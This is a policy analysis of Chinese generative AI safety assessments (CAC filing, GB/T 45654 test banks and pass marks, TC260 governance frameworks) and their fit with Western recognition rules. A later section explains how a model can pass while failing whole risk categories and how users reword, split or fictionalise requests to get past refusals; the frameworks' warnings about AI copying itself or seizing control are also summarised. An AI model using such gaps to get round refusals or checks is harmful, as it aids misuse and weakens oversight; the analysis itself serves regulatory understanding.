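# Different regulatory aims as a barrier to Western recognition of Chinese AI safety assessments

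## What does it mean to recognize another country's AI safety assessment?

An AI safety assessment checks an AI model or service against a set of requirements, often before the public can use it. In China, a company must assess a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, and submit the assessment to a regulator before opening the service to the public. The assessment tests mainly for forbidden content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. Western assessments of the most capable models focus mainly on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass harm, for example from biological weapons, large cyberattacks or an AI system that people can no longer control. A government recognizes another country's assessment when it accepts all or part of it in place of its own. The idea comes from trade in ordinary goods.

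Suppose a company in Japan makes an electric kettle and wants to sell it in the European Union. The EU has a rule to keep kettles from shocking or burning their users, so users' safety is the rule's protected interest. Someone has to show that the kettle meets the rule by testing, inspecting or certifying it, which is called conformity assessment. If a laboratory in Osaka tests the kettle and the EU accepts its report, the EU has recognized the result. If Japan accepts reports from European laboratories under the same agreement, the recognition is mutual. The EU and Japan have had an agreement of this kind since 2001, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists electrical products among the goods the agreement covers.

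Under such an agreement, the laboratory in Osaka tests against the European rule. The European Commission says that mutual recognition agreements let testing bodies in one territory show compliance with the other side's requirements, and vice versa. The agreement between Britain and Switzerland works the same way. Bodies on each side certify conformity to "the requirements of the other Party", which accepts their certificates (UK government, 2022). Each country keeps its own rule but no longer insists that its own laboratories do the testing.

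Equivalence goes further, because it is a finding that a different foreign rule achieves the same protection as one's own. If Japan required a different kind of cut-off switch in kettles, for example, the EU might conclude that a kettle built to the Japanese rule was just as safe and admit it with a Japanese certificate that it met Japanese law. The EU would then be relying on the foreign rule as well as the foreign tester.

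A Chinese AI company that has passed its safety assessment at home has been assessed against Chinese requirements. A Western government could accept that result as it stands only after finding the Chinese requirements equivalent to its own, at least for the part of the assessment it meant to accept. Under an ordinary mutual recognition agreement, a Chinese laboratory would instead run Western tests.

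For a country to accept a foreign test result, the test must measure something the country cares about (relevance), and the country must be able to believe the result (credibility). Suppose an honest, well-equipped laboratory certifies that a kettle boils a litre of water in three minutes. European inspectors could believe the figure and still not know whether the kettle might give someone an electric shock. Another laboratory might run the right shock test but belong to the kettle's manufacturer and refuse to let anyone see its data, so the inspectors could not rely on its result. More audits of the first laboratory or more shock tests by the second would not help, because each would address a condition that is already met.

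Safety assessments are harder to keep credible for AI than for household appliances, because the product can change after the test. A developer can alter a model the week after a laboratory examines it. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) describes regulators as facing moving targets, since some AI products keep changing their own properties once they are in use. A government that accepts a foreign report therefore needs some assurance that the model on sale is still the one that was tested.

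### The trade rules

Both conditions appear in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which limits how WTO members may use product rules and testing against imports. Article 2.2 forbids rules that restrict trade more than a "legitimate objective" requires. It lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, animal or plant life or health, and the environment. The words "inter alia" before the list mean that other objectives can also qualify. The list does not name political stability, though a government might try to include it under national security. It also does not name fundamental rights, which the EU's AI Act is partly meant to protect. When the EU notified the WTO of the draft Act in 2021, according to Azevedo, it gave the objectives as consumer protection and the prevention of deceptive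 practices, human health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonization.

A place on the list makes an objective lawful for a country to pursue, but it gives other countries no reason to share that objective, which equivalence requires. Under Article 2.7, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those rules "adequately fulfil the objectives of their own regulations". The importing country therefore judges the foreign rule against its own aims, and two governments can each have a legitimate rule that doesn't fulfil the other's objectives.

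Article 6 requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ from their own, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equal assurance that a product meets the applicable rule. One consideration is whether the testing body has "adequate and enduring technical competence", for which accreditation against international guides counts as evidence. A member may also accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

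None of this creates a right to recognition. Article 5.1.2 puts some pressure on the importing country by forbidding testing that is stricter than it needs for adequate confidence in the product. But the importing country must itself be satisfied about relevance under Article 2.7 and credibility under Article 6, and a government with a reasoned doubt about either has wide discretion to refuse.

It is also uncertain whether these articles apply to AI models. The WTO agreement covers "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", which means goods. Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. An AI system inside a medical scanner or a toy crosses the border as part of a good. A chatbot that runs on a server in Hangzhou and answers a user in Lyon looks much more like a service, and a model whose parameters anyone can download is harder to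 classify than either. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, considers the classification unresolved and argues that a general "goods" label is untenable. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) tests the AI Act's prohibitions against both treaties and finds possible conflicts with each.

WTO case law does not settle whether AI rules count as technical regulations. A measure is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics of that product and is mandatory. Much AI regulation instead concerns how a developer works. In a dispute over seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body held that rules about production count only when they have a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. A later panel took a broader view in a dispute over palm oil, accepting that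 being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a biofuel. By that reasoning, a panel might accept a level of risk as a characteristic of an AI system.

Governments have acted as though the goods treaty applies to AI. In March 2022 China used the committee that oversees the treaty to object to the draft AI Act, according to Azevedo. Chinese officials asked the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and to drop its authorities' power to see source code, and they later raised the Act's conformity assessment procedures as well. In October 2024 China notified a draft standard for labelling AI-generated content. The Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024), which passed the draft on to Philippine companies, lists the product covered simply as "Artificial intelligence". These actions do not settle whether the treaty legally applies. Even if a Chinese developer's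 chatbot did count as a good, the developer would gain little beyond a claim to fair consideration.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI law allows a conformity assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a "notified body", the EU's term for an independent organization with official authority to assess regulated products. According to the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the EU must have concluded an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must either meet the same standards as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Commission's *Recital 127* page links this to the EU's WTO commitments and urges the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

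The route is narrow in two ways that matter for China. It follows the kettle model, so a Chinese body authorized under Article 39 would test against the AI Act, and a company's existing Chinese assessment would gain no recognition. It also applies only to what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The Act's definition of conformity assessment, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* page, refers only to the requirements for those systems. General-purpose models, which underlie most chatbots and raise the question of catastrophic risk, have a separate chapter.

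There is no sign of an agreement with China that would open even this route. A 2023 European Commission survey document lists the EU's mutual recognition partners as Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. A recital in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) suggests that the EU picks countries with a comparable level of technical development and a compatible approach to conformity assessment.

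Little can be inferred from China's absence from the list, since Britain is absent too. British laboratories certified products for the EU market until Brexit ended their authority to do so, and in October 2025 Orgalim (2025), which represents European technology manufacturers, was still calling for an EU–UK agreement to restore it. Leaving the EU did not make those laboratories less competent. Agreements of this kind need political will and years of negotiation, so a country can lack one for reasons unrelated to the quality of its testing or the purpose of its rules.

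### The CAC, TC260 and the word anquan

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. Companies must submit safety assessments to it before a public launch, a step known as filing (*beian*, 备案). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes China's AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance.

China's labelling rules show how the CAC and TC260 divide the work. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) that the CAC and three other government bodies issued the legal measures requiring labels on AI-generated content in March 2025. TC260 and the state market regulator finalized the technical standard for how to apply the labels. Both documents took effect on the same day. Outsiders therefore need to read the standard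 as well as the law to know what a Chinese assessment measures.

China's central standard for generative AI is GB/T 45654, from 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). According to its introduction, the standard mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". One of its stated uses is to support filing.

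The standard's title contains the word *anquan* (安全), as do the titles of the other Chinese documents on AI safety discussed below. Chinese uses this one word for both "safety" and "security". The standard's own English title uses "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. A reader can't tell from either English word what kind of harm the standard is meant to prevent. The preface to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of an earlier draft with the same title, describes the standard's primary focus as content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Few English speakers would call a chatbot unsafe because it criticized a ruling party, but a Chinese official can naturally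 call a test for such criticism an *anquan* test.

In English, "safety" suggests the objective of human health or safety in Article 2.2, while "security" suggests national security, so a translator's choice of word can change which objective the whole Chinese system appears to serve. Negotiators might also sign a text on "AI safety assessment" in two languages with different ideas of what they had agreed to accept. It is safer to look at what each test measures than to rely on its title.

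A Western government might decline to accept a Chinese assessment for two reasons. The first is distrust. Western officials may doubt the assessors' independence, be unable to check their results, or suspect any assurance that comes from a strategic rival. Azevedo leans toward this explanation, naming national security and trust in foreign technology as the political obstacles to mutual recognition in AI and citing the American dispute over TikTok. If distrust is the main cause, outside inspectors or tests that a Western laboratory could repeat should make recognition possible.

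The other explanation is that the assessments protect different interests. A Chinese report could then be accurate in every line and still not tell a Western regulator what it needs to know. Inspectors would not solve this problem. One side would have to change what it tests for, or the two sides would have to limit their agreement to the tests they both want. Both explanations can also be true, since an assessment mostly about matters outside a Western regulator's concern might still include a few relevant tests whose results nobody outside China can check.

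## What must a Chinese generative AI service prove before it opens to the public?

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to show the CAC that the model seldom produces forbidden content, refuses most of the questions it should refuse, and still answers ordinary questions about China. Much of the rest of the assessment is checking records, such as those on where the training data came from and how the company handles complaints. The company may carry out the whole assessment itself.

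### Which services need an assessment

The duty rests on three sets of rules. The oldest dates from November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when the CAC began to require security assessments of online services "having public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". GB/T 45654 still uses the phrase, in a slightly different English translation. The 2018 definition, translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Stanford University's DigiChina, 2018), covers forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public "to engage in specific activities". It doesn't name chatbots, but a chatbot that answers questions for millions of people easily fits the last category.

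Under the 2018 rules, an assessor checks whether the service verifies its users' real identities, keeps logs of what they post and can give technical help to police and state security investigators. The assessor also looks at safeguards against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". Western writing on AI safety uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of machines rather than crowds.

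A second set of rules, covering algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, took effect in March 2022. These rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), created the algorithm registry. A provider in the public-opinion category must register its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service and attach its own assessment of the algorithm. If the documents are complete, officials have 30 working days to accept them and issue a registration number. Another article of the rules also requires a security assessment.

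The CAC and six other government bodies then issued rules specifically for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, provides the English text as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, protect other people's rights, and make their services transparent and accurate. Article 17 applies both older duties, the security assessment and the algorithm filing, to generative AI services in the public-opinion category. Both duties were still in force in April 2026, when the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 described the algorithm rules to companies in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

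The Interim Measures don't cover AI that a company or university develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank's assistant for its own staff therefore needs no filing under them, though a chatbot for the bank's customers might. A Chinese company could also offer a model only to customers abroad and never go through the assessment, so a Western regulator can't assume that a model has passed just because its developer is Chinese.

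Foreign companies that serve the Chinese public are not exempt. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by the lawyers 解 and 赵, recounts that two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services and told their developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China. Other foreign products have gone through the procedure. *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, links to news that Apple's AI features have completed filing for use on its tablets and laptops.

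### Who carries out the assessment and who signs it

The Interim Measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260 first explained this in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). GB/T 45654, the national standard developed from it, took effect on 1 November 2025.

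Companies needed instructions quickly, and TC260 can issue a technical document without the open call for drafters that a standard requires. According to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardization for European standards bodies, no European company was among the main drafters in 2024. Foreign companies could ask the drafters questions in closed meetings and email comments. TC260 opened drafting more widely for the 2025 standard, but the roughly forty organizations listed in the standard are all Chinese. They include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some companies that must pass the test helped write it.

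Under the 2024 text, a provider may assess its own service or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, the report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the whole assessment, and the manager in charge of the part on legality. The legal representative may sign in two capacities. The signatures make clear who is responsible for a false report, but all the signatories work for the company. The 2025 standard has no clause on signatures, though it names outside evaluation institutions among its intended users.

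An assessment report can also include failures. Under the 2024 text, the assessor marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The company must explain the reason for any failure, and it may argue that another measure has the same effect or describe how it plans to comply later. The overall conclusion can then be that the service partly meets the requirements. The text doesn't rule out filing with a partial result, so a filing number alone doesn't prove that a service met every requirement.

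### Filing with the CAC

A company files twice, and the two procedures are easy to confuse because Chinese officials call both *beian*. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for Guangzhou companies from 广州市工业和信息化局, explains the difference. For the algorithm registry, a company submits a letter of commitment, a description of how it meets its responsibilities for algorithm safety, its own assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication. For the generative AI service, it applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office. A successful service receives a number and a place on a public list.

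The algorithm rules allow a provider to file shortly after launch. But the 2018 rules require the security assessment report before a new service goes online, and the Guangzhou guide describes model filing as a filing for launch.

An app that only calls a model already on the list has a simpler route. Its provider registers it with the local CAC office, a step called *dengji* (登记).

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. These are the latest totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared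 with 446 in all of 2025.

Few people see the assessment report. Under the 2018 rules it goes to the cyberspace authorities and the police, who review it on paper and can inspect the company on site. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection to protect the state and commercial secrets they learn. None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to publish the report. A foreign official can look up a service's filing number but can't learn from it how the model scored. The Interim Measures do not expressly stop a company from giving its own report to a foreign regulator, but it might hesitate to send politically sensitive test questions abroad.

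### Duties after launch

Once a service is open, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Under the Interim Measures, it must also label generated images and video, run a complaints channel and take steps to keep children from becoming addicted. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the content to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service for illegal activities, if necessary by ending their access, and report them too. Inspectors can ask for details of the training data and the algorithm.

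GB/T 45654 also calls for staff to monitor the service and for a new in-house assessment after each important update. This partly addresses the problem that a developer can change a model after the test. But the standard does not define an important update or require the new results to go to the CAC. The 2018 rules do require a new report in some cases, such as when new technology or a marked rise in users greatly changes a service's influence on public opinion.

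A provider that fails to enter its algorithm in the registry risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large technology company. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service, which would hurt far more. By July 2026, the first phase of a CAC enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Those 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by October. Unless the CAC counts products very differently in the two cases, most of them had never been through either procedure.

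### The 31 risks

Both the 2024 text and the 2025 standard list 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five clauses of Article 4. The company must write test questions on all 31 risks. It must also compile a library of at least 10,000 keywords to filter training data and check answers. The library has to cover only the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
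|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | None |
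| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medical or financial services | 20 | None |

The first group puts criticism of the political system under the same heading as terrorism and pornography. Some of the other risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator. The list of 31 risks doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. A question about making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism, danger to health or the catch-all for illegal content, but a company can meet the minimum numbers of test questions without including one. The 2024 text does tell providers to watch for long-term risks, including help with such weapons, but it sets no test for these risks.

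### The tests and their pass marks

The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" content, meaning it has any of the risks in the first four groups, the company may not use that source. The company repeats the check after collecting the data, filters everything it has kept, then tests the filtered data. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the process as focused on content control, with some attention to personal information and intellectual property.

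To test the model itself, the company builds three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and an answer passes if it contains none of those risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the political and discrimination risks. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refused every question would do well on the first two banks but fail the third.

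The table below shows the current numbers from Appendix B of GB/T 45654, with the changes since 2024.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | The sample is now 4,000 for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | The sample is now 10% of each type |
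| Answers on the 31 risks, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | None |
| Answers on the 31 risks, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | In 2024, keywords and classification models each had a separate test |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

Most of the numbers are the same in both texts, but the 2025 question banks must also cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates. A company whose chatbot also works in English can no longer test it only in Chinese. This makes the results somewhat more useful to a foreign regulator.

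The two texts also give the numbers different legal weight. The 2024 text required the sample sizes and pass marks but only recommended the sizes of the question banks. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for safe answers as requirements in its main text, and puts the other numbers, including the 95% refusal rate, in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

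### Why companies follow a recommended standard

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", so a company does not break the law merely by departing from the standard. But Article 17 makes the assessment compulsory, and the CAC decides whether to accept the filing. Officials expect companies to use GB/T 45654, and a company that preferred another method would have to persuade them that it worked equally well. The 2024 text allowed other methods if the company gave a detailed explanation and proof.

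Scholars disagree about how freely the CAC can reject a company. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* contrasts two views of the algorithm registry. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators have in practice run something closer to a licensing system by withholding acceptance.

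The wording of the algorithm rules supports Zhang's account, since officials must accept a complete set of documents within 30 working days, or about six weeks. Practice seems closer to Sheehan's description, at least for companies that file their own models. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that the CAC has required companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to submit their models for government testing. Officials asked the models questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping, and also looked at how the companies had trained the models and kept them safe. The tests took months, according to someone who works at a Hangzhou AI firm. The process has since become faster, but Beijing officials still put the average at two months in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Zhang's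 account may better fit the local registration of apps, because another company has already filed the underlying model.

A regulator abroad might be reassured if the CAC asks its own questions, because the assessment would then not rest only on the company's own tests. But the regulator would need to know what the CAC asked and how the model answered, and the CAC does not have to publish either. The pass marks in GB/T 45654 apply to the company's own tests, so they do not show how strict the officials are.

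### What a 90% pass mark leaves open

The smallest main question bank that the 2024 text recommends has 2,000 questions. The 17 political and discrimination risks need at least 50 questions each, or 850 in total, and the other 14 risks need at least 20 each, or 280 in total. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. If it uses them all for politics and discrimination, the bank will have 1,720 questions on those risks and 280 on the other 14.

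A tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the question bank, and the model passes if no more than 100 of its answers are unsafe. This measures the average rate of unsafe answers well. Because the sample is half the bank, the result for a model near the pass mark will usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of its result on the whole bank.

A model can pass while failing every question on one risk, because neither text sets a pass mark for each risk. The sample will contain about ten questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health. If the model answered all of them unsafely, its score would fall by about one percentage point. It could fail all of the roughly 70 questions on the seven risks to other people's rights and still score about 93% if it made no other mistakes.

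The stricter refusal test has the same weakness. A bank of 500 questions may contain only 20 on a given political risk, so a sample of 300 will include about 12. The model is allowed to answer up to 15 questions it should have refused, so it could answer every question on that risk and usually still pass. This bank also doesn't have to cover the health risk.

The average rate of unsafe answers is the right measure for many of the 31 risks. If a chatbot sometimes insults people because of their age or occupation, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of insults. But a single complete answer may be enough to help someone make a weapon, and the test counts a working recipe for a poison as one unsafe answer, the same as an insult.

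A person who wants the recipe can also keep asking. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten attempts and 99% after 44. Even if a model gave unsafe answers only 1% of the time, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse the same request every time, in which case these figures are too high. But a determined user can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or present it as fiction, and then carry on with whatever works, so the figures could also be too low. A score of 90%, or even 99%, on a fixed set of questions doesn't show which is true. To find out, testers would have to choose a dangerous goal and try hard to reach it. They would also have to check whether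 the model's help worked, which a test for forbidden content does not require.

The Chinese rules put some obstacles in the way of a persistent user. The 2024 text required providers to act, for example by suspending the service, against anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy requests three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets the provider set the number. Five attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would still give a user a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, but where a service checks real identities, a suspended user can't easily come back under another name. Providers must also screen what users type, while the 90% test measures the model's raw output. A chatbot that has filed in China may therefore be a good deal harder to misuse than its pass mark suggests. These obstacles disappear once a company releases the model's weights, because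 anyone can then run it on their own computer and try as often as they like.

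## How far do China's official documents address catastrophic risk?

TC260 has been writing about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control since February 2024, but almost all of this writing is non-binding guidance. The national standard for filing does not require tests for either danger, and it omits the only sentence about them in an earlier document.

### The sentence that disappeared

TC260's first instructions for the safety assessment, the technical document TC260-003, included a sentence on long-term risks. It required providers to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as someone using generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. CSET's translation uses "shall", which indicates a requirement rather than advice. But TC260 put the sentence among the general provisions and did not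 name these dangers among the 31 risks that companies had to test. Companies and officials therefore had no way to prove whether a company had paid them enough attention.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a 2024 draft of the national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, came out less than three months later and omitted the sentence. Instead, it gives an overview of the "key issues that generative AI services currently face", citing cybersecurity, data security and personal information as examples.

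The final standard, GB/T 45654, has neither the overview nor the sentence. CSET's full translation does not mention malware, biological or chemical weapons, or AI that deceives people or copies itself. Two provisions come fairly close to addressing these risks. Providers must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker could trigger, and the model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme". The inspections protect the model from attackers. The refusal requirement could cover a request for help with a weapon, but the company still chooses the test questions.

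Neither text gives a reason for the change. The word "currently" in the draft suggests that the drafters wanted a standard for present problems. Another possible reason is that the final standard's appendix gives each requirement an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging it, which would be hard to write for a duty to pay close attention. TC260 also soon covered the subject elsewhere, in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. Companies don't have to follow that framework when they file.

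### The first version of the Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI risks and suggests countermeasures. It divides the risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself (such as biased training data or stolen model parameters), and application risks, which come from how people use it.

The application risks include most of the dangers that Western governments call catastrophic. AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It could find software flaws automatically and help people build cyber weapons. In the future it might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI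 risks".

Other entries on the list concern quite different interests. The first application risk is that AI-generated content could threaten national security and "ideological security", among other things. TC260 also lists "cognitive warfare" and the danger that other countries will disrupt the supply of chips and software. Loss of control comes last, in a group of ethical risks, just after the danger that AI will change traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

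To reduce the danger from weapons, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive weapons information out of training data and to get better at tracing what customers use AI for. For ethical risks, which include both discrimination and AI systems that copy themselves, its first recommendations were to filter training data and check outputs. Those measures suit discrimination better than self-copying.

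### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT, the country's computer emergency response centre, released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, find nearly thirty risks in the framework and note that Alibaba and Huawei took part. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), reports that TC260 gave two technical reasons for the update: reasoning models had made AI much more capable, and the open release of small, efficient models had made it easier to deploy.

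| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application and "derivative" risks to society, such as lost jobs and heavy use of electricity and water |
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill needed | Also explains where a model gets the knowledge |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk | Also a governing principle |
| Reused and open-weight models | Flaws spread to later models | Also, criminals can train malicious models |
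| Grading | A general idea | Five levels of risk |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by who must act | Arranged by stage, from development to use |

The passage on weapons describes two ways a model can gain dangerous knowledge. Training data collected from many sources may contain the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to design, make and use weapons.

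It again advises excluding sensitive data from training. This addresses the first route but not the second, because a model can look up information that was not in its training data. A developer who has filtered the data also doesn't know what the finished model can do, so someone still has to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could give real help towards causing a catastrophe.

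Framework 2.0's warning that AI might become self-aware and compete with humans for control, which Jiang presents as a striking part of the document, was already in version 1.0 in nearly the same words. TC260's recommended response changed more. "Trustworthy application" and preventing loss of control became a governing principle, and a new appendix calls for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. TC260 also wants developers to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would work best while the model runs on machines that the developer controls, because the developer can't use them to stop a copy that someone else has downloaded.

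Framework 2.0 does discuss such copies, and Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260's two main concerns were that flaws in a widely used base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain an open model for their own purposes. TC260 suggests assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment might catch an accidental defect, but it would do little about a criminal who retrains the model.

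Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's attention to content risks as unwavering and expect these risks to remain its top priority. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by Jiang, said that the section on risks to society went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A Western law on frontier models would normally cover humanity's long-term survival but not social stability, at least in the sense that Chinese regulators give it.

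### Grading the risks

Framework 2.0 grades the seriousness of a risk by the AI's level of intelligence, the type of application and the scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications. It also wants industry regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields.

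China could begin to require tests for catastrophic risk through a grading standard, since a high grade could trigger them. But the three factors are not well suited to this. A shopping assistant with 100 million users would rank far higher on scale than a powerful model used by a few hundred biologists. Counting users, like the 90% pass mark, works better for insults than for weapons, because one user may be enough for a biological attack. Level of intelligence is more relevant, though a model can be good at mathematics and still be of little help with a pathogen. Officials would need to add a measure of dangerous capabilities or define intelligence to include them.

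### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026 and keeps the three classes of risk and the principle on loss of control. The preface describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that online failures can now spread to the physical world.

TC260 also updated its passage on loss of control, which in 2024 described something AI might do one day. In 2026 it wrote that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, speeding up progress. It added that whether the pace and direction of this progress will escape human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance", in a literal translation.

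Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An appendix on managing their risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for grading. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a copy of the announcement from the official news agency Xinhua, lists a CAC technical centre among the organizations that helped write the Framework, so the regulator's staff probably know the material well. TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation its first priority.

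### What companies have to do

TC260 has moved quickly on standards since the first Framework, though mostly for risks other than catastrophic ones. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted that technical standards plans from this period included frontier risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, some of the planned standards had taken effect by October 2025, and the ones they name are about labelling AI-generated content.

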